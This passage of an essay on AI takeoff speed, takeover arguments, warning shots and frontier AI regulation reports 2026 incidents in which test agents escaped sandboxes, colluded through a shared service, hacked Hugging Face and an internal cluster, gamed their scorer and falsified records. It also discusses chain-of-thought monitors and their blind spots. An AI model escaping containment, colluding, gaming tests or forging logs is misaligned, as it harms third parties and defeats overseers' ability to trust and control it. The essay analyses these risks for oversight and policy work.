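times as long as the one before it. The table shows how much depends on *r* if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | a little over 3 years |
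| 1.5 | 0.79 times | a little over 2 years |

When *r* is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress slows. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, even with no added chips. Taken literally, the formula for *r* = 1.5 fits infinitely many doublings into 29 months, which is impossible because a given chip can do only so much. The value of *r* would have to fall at some point, and the practical question is how much the software improves before then.

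Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought tried to answer this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They considered initial values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, and let *r* decline as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Because the range for *r* runs from well below 1 to well above it, the evidence does not settle whether there would be an explosion at all.

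In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that AI does all the research and ask whether progress would now keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They estimate their equivalent of *r* at about 1. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a given result requires, has roughly tripled each year, but so have staff and the computing used for experiments.

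Whether the loop between better models and faster research can sustain itself depends partly on how much a better model adds to research. On past data, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the loop, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, so a full point has to raise it by about 15%.

To see how near this is, the economists compare two Claude models 16 points apart. One was released in early 2025, when the evidence showed no clear gain for engineers, and the other in 2026. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey this year that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. At that rate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, and probably less, since the economists think fourfold is an overestimate. But they expect the figure to rise, because the move from GPT-4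 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may produce only a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computing cost has two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If the parts cost the same at the start, making one free halves the total, and the cost then stops falling until AI learns to improve the other part. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in speed. Progress may also accelerate in tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, without accelerating in messier work. There would then be little sign in the economy of what was happening in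 the laboratories.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, on its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If Claude did a quarter of all the working hours instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster. According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5.

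METR's visit to Anthropic gave outsiders their best look at the loop so far. METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae reports that it considers this number very uncertain. The result surprised people who follow the field closely. Zvi notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

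This does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Anthropic doubled its pace while it was adding computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if it stopped adding more. Anthropic researchers told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants and that work done entirely by AI plays a small part, though METR saw signs that this part would soon grow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", and he noted METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

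The employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, that doubling would pass the 15% threshold only if fewer than about five index points separated the two models. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them. A faster engineer may also still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

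METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In an early trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In an update, METR (2026) found that returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no change. The true gain may be larger, because developers who relied on AI most were more likely to keep themselves or their tasks out of the experiment. When Anthropic cited a survey of its staff in a risk report in February, METR (2026) replied that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR also criticised the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

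METR's main finding has weaknesses too. It relies on benchmarks of easily checked tasks, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster than it is. METR did not expect a shortage of ideas, chips or data to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and has no confidence in this conclusion.

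On this evidence, AI is already speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that the speedup can sustain itself. The estimates are close enough to the threshold for that, and have changed fast enough, that a smooth trend in benchmark scores could steepen sharply within a year or two.

### Models the public has not seen

The public cannot use the models that produced this acceleration. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times, the figure in the technical document for the released model Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9 times.

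When progress speeds up, the gap between a company's internal model and the best public one grows even if the release delay stays the same. Suppose a company always uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the internal model can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the best public model can. If it doubles every two months, the ratio is eight. On the day of release, outsiders would see a sudden jump that does not appear in the company's own records.

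Most people would not notice the sudden change even then. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that improvements to its models hardly matter to the average ChatGPT user, because the chatbot already answers everyday questions well enough. The advances showed up in coding agents, which most journalists and politicians never use.

Companies have good reasons to withhold a model, since they need time to test it and a dangerous model does less harm in fewer hands. But a model can act before its release, because its developer gives it code to write and computers to run it on. A law that covers only released products would miss this stage. A withheld model is also a target for thieves. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Christiano's worry that if a company delayed a very powerful system for safety reasons, the system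 or the techniques behind it would probably leak. A rival or a foreign government would then gain overnight what its developer had built over months.

The comparison fits in that an alien civilization's technology would be just as invisible to people on Earth. But with AI, someone on Earth has the data, and a law or contract can require them to share it.

### The first attempt that has to succeed

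Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can't rely on their past experience with an AI system to keep them safe once it can overpower them. In most fields, engineers learn from failures such as collapsed bridges and exploded rockets, and build better ones. People can learn about AI this way only while it is too weak to take control. An AI that behaves well at that stage may do so because it has no better option, and the only way to test how it would behave if it could take control is to give it that ability. If the first system able to take over tries and succeeds, its makers won't get a second attempt.

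On this account, it matters little that known companies built the system in small steps. Once it is able to win a conflict with humanity, people are in the same position as if aliens had landed, facing a stronger party whose aims they can no longer correct. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task of getting those aims right to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. The argument does not require a sudden jump in ability, because a system that improves gradually can still become strong enough to win.

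Christiano agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that some failures would be irrecoverable, but he did not think this meant that earlier attempts teach us nothing about the attempt that must succeed. Researchers can train weaker systems that deceive people or chase high scores, and study what stops this behavior. If progress is continuous, the first system able to take over will be only slightly more capable than the previous one, which people will already have observed.

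The capability an AI system would need to overpower humanity also depends on humanity's defenses. If slightly weaker AI systems have already repaired software and are guarding computer networks, a takeover would require a more capable system than it would today. There may therefore be no single attempt that decides the outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to this, because people need time to use what they learn. Ten generations of weaker models help a lot if they arrive over ten years and companies install them everywhere, but far less if they arrive within eight months and stay inside one laboratory. A faster research loop shortens the time between the last harmless failure and the first fatal one. When a developer deploys its strongest models only internally, defenders elsewhere have to work with older ones. And if a takeover takes a long chain of steps, the model that completes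 it may be only slightly more reliable than one that failed at step 22.

The argument about a critical attempt is therefore strongest when improvement is fast and hidden. It is much weaker when several companies gradually release comparable models and defenders use them, because no developer's system is then far ahead of the defences it would have to beat. This holds whether or not the technology advances in jumps.

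### Christiano's lectures in Toronto

Christiano, whose 2018 essay defined a slow takeoff for the gradualists, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's feedback and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, but was not speaking on its behalf. He opened the lectures with the claim he called most important, that the risk of AI taking over within three years is high.

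He used "takeover" to mean AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now. According to the transcript *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He said he had no quantitative model or class of similar cases to base a probability on, so any number was a subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and easily as they could. He did not expect them to do that, so he hoped the chance would be much lower, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies.

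In 2023 Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that very powerful AI had a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, figures that Patel called relatively modest in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. On Patel's podcast this November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He said his most obvious mistake had been expecting much slower progress. In September, Infobae reports, he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By November he thought the risk for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. These numbers are roughly consistent, since a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a 50% chance of then losing control would give a risk of about 17%.

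In two months, Christiano raised his estimate that AI progress would accelerate in a sustained way from 50% to about two thirds, though he said he had low confidence in the data. He based the change on METR's report on Anthropic and on mathematics, where he said AI had produced more progress in October than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but AI companies are also putting more money into automating it.

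A proof can be checked immediately, whereas an idea for training a better model often requires a large experiment, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about AI research that is limited by computing power. Superintelligence also doesn't lead to a takeover without further steps. In Christiano's account, models trained to get high scores may conclude that the surest way to a high score is to control whoever awards it, and then take over more and more to protect what they have gained. Zvi, who shares much of his alarm, lists several ways this could end sooner. The AI might get its reward and lose interest, it might judge the attempt too risky, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

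Infobae also cites the technology site Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. That incentive would not explain much about Christiano, who published modest forecasts while it existed.

Christiano's new scenario, to which he gives a one-in-three chance, fits poorly with his old definition of a slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived within a year, while the economy was still growing at about 3%, there would be no time for the four-year doubling of output that his 2018 essay expected first. By that definition, the scenario would probably be a fast takeoff. It would resemble what Yudkowsky predicted in their 2021 debate, even if every benchmark rose smoothly up to that point.

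He still differs from Yudkowsky in expecting warning signs, and he told the audience that people tracking the field had already seen roughly the signs one might expect shortly before something very bad. Because the notice may be short, he thinks developers should probably slow down now, while the models are still manageable, and use the time to build the security and oversight that would let them stop later. A company that waited until its models were dangerous would have to slow down while progress was accelerating and others were trying to steal its best system, without reliable ways to tell whether that system was under control.

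## Whether early failures give usable warning

Christiano's advice to slow down while the models are still manageable assumes that people will recognise the warning signs. An alien fleet would land once, and anything humanity learned from the landing would come too late. AI developers, by contrast, can build a weak system, see how it fails and fix the problems they find before building a stronger one. This is probably the best reason to think that a gradual arrival is safer than an invasion, and in 2026 several AI systems failed badly enough to test it.

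### The case for learning by release

OpenAI has long defended its releases with this reasoning. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, is better than a sudden one because people would have time to try the systems, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* quotes the company's wish to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can avoid.

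In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could practise only by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a model helps safety because real users reveal problems that a laboratory would miss.

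Learning from early failures can work on a small scale. After a model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause an agent's session, then replayed the earlier sessions to see whether the monitor would catch the behaviour. The company also thinks that studying real systems can inform larger choices, including whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement (*AI progress and recommendations*).

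Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected that the 2025 statement subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company*, 2025). That rule would make it hard to learn from failures, since early signs of a new problem are rarely incontrovertible. OpenAI had itself cautioned that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

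A warning shot is a limited failure that shows a danger before a much larger failure of the same kind. It is useful only if somebody notices it and understands it, those who need to know hear of it and act on it, and it resembles the later danger closely enough for the lesson to carry over. If, for illustration, each of these five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time. With three independent failures, the chance that at least one gives a usable warning would rise to about 70%. But failures inside one company are unlikely to be independent, because whatever kept people from understanding the first will probably keep them from understanding the next.

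### Ten weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, explain how it happened.

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models in sandboxes, which are virtual computers closed off from its other systems and often from the internet. The sandboxes in this case shared a service that supplied them with software. In May, agents that OpenAI meant to work alone found that they could use the service to leave each other notes. The first note asked whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own. Some agents also used the service to reach the internet.

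The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and return a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to know the models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible. The agents seldom gave up. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

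OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, to investigate the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's own customer data was not affected.

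The agents worked out early how to produce the correct flags. But from reading about the test, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. They gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

The table puts the events beside what OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
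|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights, rebuilt the service and restricted access |
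| 8 July | Got back online and built a new message board, a day after tests resumed | Nothing |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 to 20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI got in touch, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so while dealing with its own break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that the attack came from its own test (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

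### What people noticed and what they understood

Sixty-nine days passed between the first note and the day OpenAI made the connection. One team saw the message board in May and another set of responders saw it in June, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know that it existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

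The decision of 27 June is the most telling. The responders had the right explanation available, that an agent test was using a software service as a message board and a way into the network, but they let the test run. Their choice was understandable, because testers had asked the agents to attack software and so they expected suspicious activity. A test of dangerous behaviour is a poor source of warning signs unless someone has decided in advance what would count as too much.

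OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors for this purpose. These are AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag anything alarming. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is only somewhat encouraging, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight on the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident, and a monitor that catches a known attack may miss a new one. Monitors can also read only what a model writes, and GPT-6 Astra can already do fairly long tasks without writing out any reasoning.

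People also disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI's technical report described agents that cheated by looking for the solutions online. The outside investigators thought the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, since the agents no longer needed the answers. OpenAI's shorter account comes close to this view. A developer can hide the answers better if agents want the answers, but agents that want to defeat whatever judges them are a problem for every test the developer runs.

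Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, follows AI risk for a living and had read the first public accounts, but she was still badly wrong about five things, which she lists in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had imagined that a handful of agents escaped separately and occasionally left each other notes, and she had assumed that they wanted the answer keys. She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to try to alter the records of what they had done. She learned otherwise by reading raw transcripts during visits to OpenAI's offices, so anyone who had only the company's first announcement would have learned the wrong lesson.

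### Who hears about a failure

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). That was quick, and the two long reports that followed five weeks later reveal far more than companies usually do about their failures. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on them, the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, which is less flattering than calling it a security failure alone.

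OpenAI still set the limits of the outside inquiry. The investigators worked at the company for six days over three visits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period started on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the events in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the affair. The outsiders therefore examined how the agents behaved but not why 69 days passed, which matters at least as much to anyone who hopes to learn from the next incident.

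OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. More worrying, they say in a footnote that they knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their findings. Still, when disclosure is voluntary, the people best placed to criticise a company have a reason to be gentle with it. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't grant it.

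Other failures took longer to become public. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model were involved, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, so people outside the company may have waited three months or more to hear of the earliest problem. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

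The longest delay with known dates was 84 days. An AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government received the report on 10 September. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in 84 days. By the time a government hears about such a failure, the developers may already be testing a considerably more capable system.

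Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to keep systematic records and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. Without such records, there is no way to tell whether the 44 cases mean that failures are common or that people have started looking for them.

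### The fixes, and what got past them

Some safety researchers object to the learning argument because fixes often remove a symptom without addressing its cause. OpenAI's first repair in July closely fits this pattern. On 5 and 6 July its security team closed the routes the agents had used, cancelled their credentials and rebuilt the shared service. This also accidentally wiped the message board, which the leaders in charge did not know existed. Tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were online again and had built a new board by a different method.

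OpenAI had repaired the service, but the model that drove the break-in was unchanged. It had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board, and OpenAI found that unauthorised contact between agents had become more frequent over one of the training runs that produced it. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had also increased, and training had rewarded them, so repairing one service did little to change the model's tendency to probe. Even shutting that model down would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights.

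The second round of fixes went much further. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the model that drove the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol trains or takes tests with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents that report a broken task or stop safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Anthropic halted outside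 cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These measures address causes as well as symptoms, but they did not prevent the next failure. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to other incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

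On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is what should happen if the learning argument is right. The developer tested a model, found the kind of failure it had learned to look for and kept the model off the market, probably at great expense.

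The September events also look better than the July ones in how quickly OpenAI responded. It needed 69 days to grasp what its agents were doing in the spring, and at most five to stop and report the failure of 20 September. But the September failure was much smaller, which probably made it easier to deal with. Shelving a release also protects only the public, and every failure at OpenAI described here happened or began inside the company.

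This last point is especially awkward for iterative deployment. The 2025 statement assumed that a company facing unacceptable risks would first test its models in secure, controlled settings, then learn the rest from real users. In July, the danger arose in the controlled setting. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so a policy of careful release would not have affected it.

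### Whether the dangerous system would fail visibly

Even if companies noticed every small failure and fixed its cause, Yudkowsky and Soares would still object that a system may behave well only while it is too weak to take over. A safety test is informative only if trustworthy and untrustworthy models pass at different rates. If a trustworthy model and one that is waiting until it can take over both pass 99% of the time, passing doesn't change the odds that a model is trustworthy.

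The July agents wrote their plans in plain language, called themselves a "swarm" and discussed whether their actions were allowed, rather than biding their time. But they also tried to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained places where an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These falsifications were minor and meant to fool the automatic scorer, but the people investigating the incident read the same transcripts. They could not rule out more extensive deception, because better forgeries are harder to find.

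Cotra therefore calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. She thinks it went more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. Another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden operation on the company's own computers. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to do this within about six months of her writing in August. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. These estimates are her personal judgement, not measurements. OpenAI regards the incident as an outlier, produced by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

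The July incident gives some support to the less worried view, because the agents did not all act together. Some read the message board, realised what was happening and left. One wrote on the board that it would not take part in the attack, and a few even took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. A conspiracy of 1,200 members is hard to keep secret. If each had a 1% chance of giving it away, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so is about six in a million. Copies of the same model are far from independent, though, and would tend to make the same choice. A leak also helps only if someone notices it, and in July hundreds of agents went on revealing the plan in writing for days.

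How well the lessons apply also depends on what the later danger looks like. Christiano fears that models will take over in order to control their own scores. The July agents did a small version of this when they looked for ways to replace the program under attack, alter the logs and tamper with the scoring. If he is right, the incident was the right kind of warning, and research on why it happened bears directly on the catastrophe he describes. If the danger is instead a system that hides its aims from the beginning, the July agents resemble it much less, and developers who fix what went wrong in July could become falsely confident.

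### Three Mile Island

In an interview with The Guardian, Geoffrey Hinton compared the summer's incidents to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) and Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* both report the interview. He saw that accident as a warning, with the real disaster still to come. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes his forecast: "Either later this year or next year we’ll see Chernobyl". By Chernobyl he meant an AI attack that causes a huge power failure or shuts down the financial system for a week. He thought humanity would recover and world leaders other than Donald Trump would finally take notice. He repeated the warning to Channel 4 News later in November. Kennedy (2026), in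 *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, introduces that interview with his talk of "alien beings".

Hinton's forecast assumes that the summer's failures were not enough to make people act. Habituation could explain this. Someone who hears about rogue agents every few weeks, and sees life go on as normal each time, may reasonably conclude that they don't matter much. Inside a company, cheating by models can become a routine nuisance, and the responders who let the test run on 27 June may have seen it that way. But OpenAI responded more strongly to each failure in 2026, first with a repair that took two days, then with a two-week pause in some training, and then with a much broader pause. Habituation may take longer than one summer to set in, or it may affect governments and the public more than the engineers who have to clean up after the failures.

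A blackout would get governments' attention, but they might learn the wrong lesson from it. Hinton's Chernobyl could be the work of criminals or a hostile state using AI as a weapon. Governments would then learn the useful lesson of guarding power stations and banks against AI attacks, but they would learn little about AI systems that pursue their own aims.

The nuclear comparison also shows that reforms made after one accident may not prevent the next one elsewhere. American operators and regulators changed a great deal after Three Mile Island, but their reforms could not prevent the Chernobyl accident seven years later, in a Soviet reactor of a different design. Likewise, OpenAI's new monitors and pauses apply only to its own models. The company expects many other models to reach comparable abilities soon, including open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run or alter.

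## What it changes that known companies build AI

A government can write rules for every company that trains powerful models because it knows who those companies are, whereas OpenAI's new rules bind only OpenAI. The companies have offices, bank accounts, suppliers and employees who may reveal what they know. Nobody can subpoena, license, sue or bargain with an approaching alien fleet. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, someone on X suggested televised trials of technology executives, and Senator Ed Markey replied, "They are going to need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

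The companies that build AI have investors, customers and rivals, who give them reasons to hurry. An alien invasion would put all of humanity on one side, whereas some people profit if AI arrives early, at least while things go well.

### Six points of control

Building and selling a frontier model takes several steps that a government can see and regulate. The table gives a working example for each.

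| Point of control | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Illinois and New York laws on large developers | Binding from January 2027, with Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Chip supply | US export licences | Binding now |
| Data centres | US rule on renting restricted chips abroad | Interim rule of November 2026 |
| Release decisions | US government review before release | Voluntary |
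| Liability | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Power to compel evidence |
| General AI law | Article 101 of the EU AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so a law can use the size of a training run to define which companies it covers. Illinois law SB 315 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today. As written, the law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based.

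Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's AI safety law. They must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that they must let employees report dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates on their reports.

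An auditor who finds that a company followed the law has not shown that its models are safe. The law also does not require a company to get a licence before starting a training run. The audits do not come until about 18 months after the governor signed the law in July 2026. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the models in use by then will handle tasks more than 20 times as long as models could in July 2026.

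New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. A new office in the department can write further rules as technology changes, without the state having to pass a new law each time, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

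The European Union can fine companies much more. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include breaking the Act's rules, supplying misleading information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing it access to a model. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently.

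A European Commission guide explains that the EU's rules apply to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A model that a company keeps for its own use may therefore fall outside them. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the penalties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The power to fine remains in the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

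### Chips, buildings and releases

The United States already requires American companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department before selling advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

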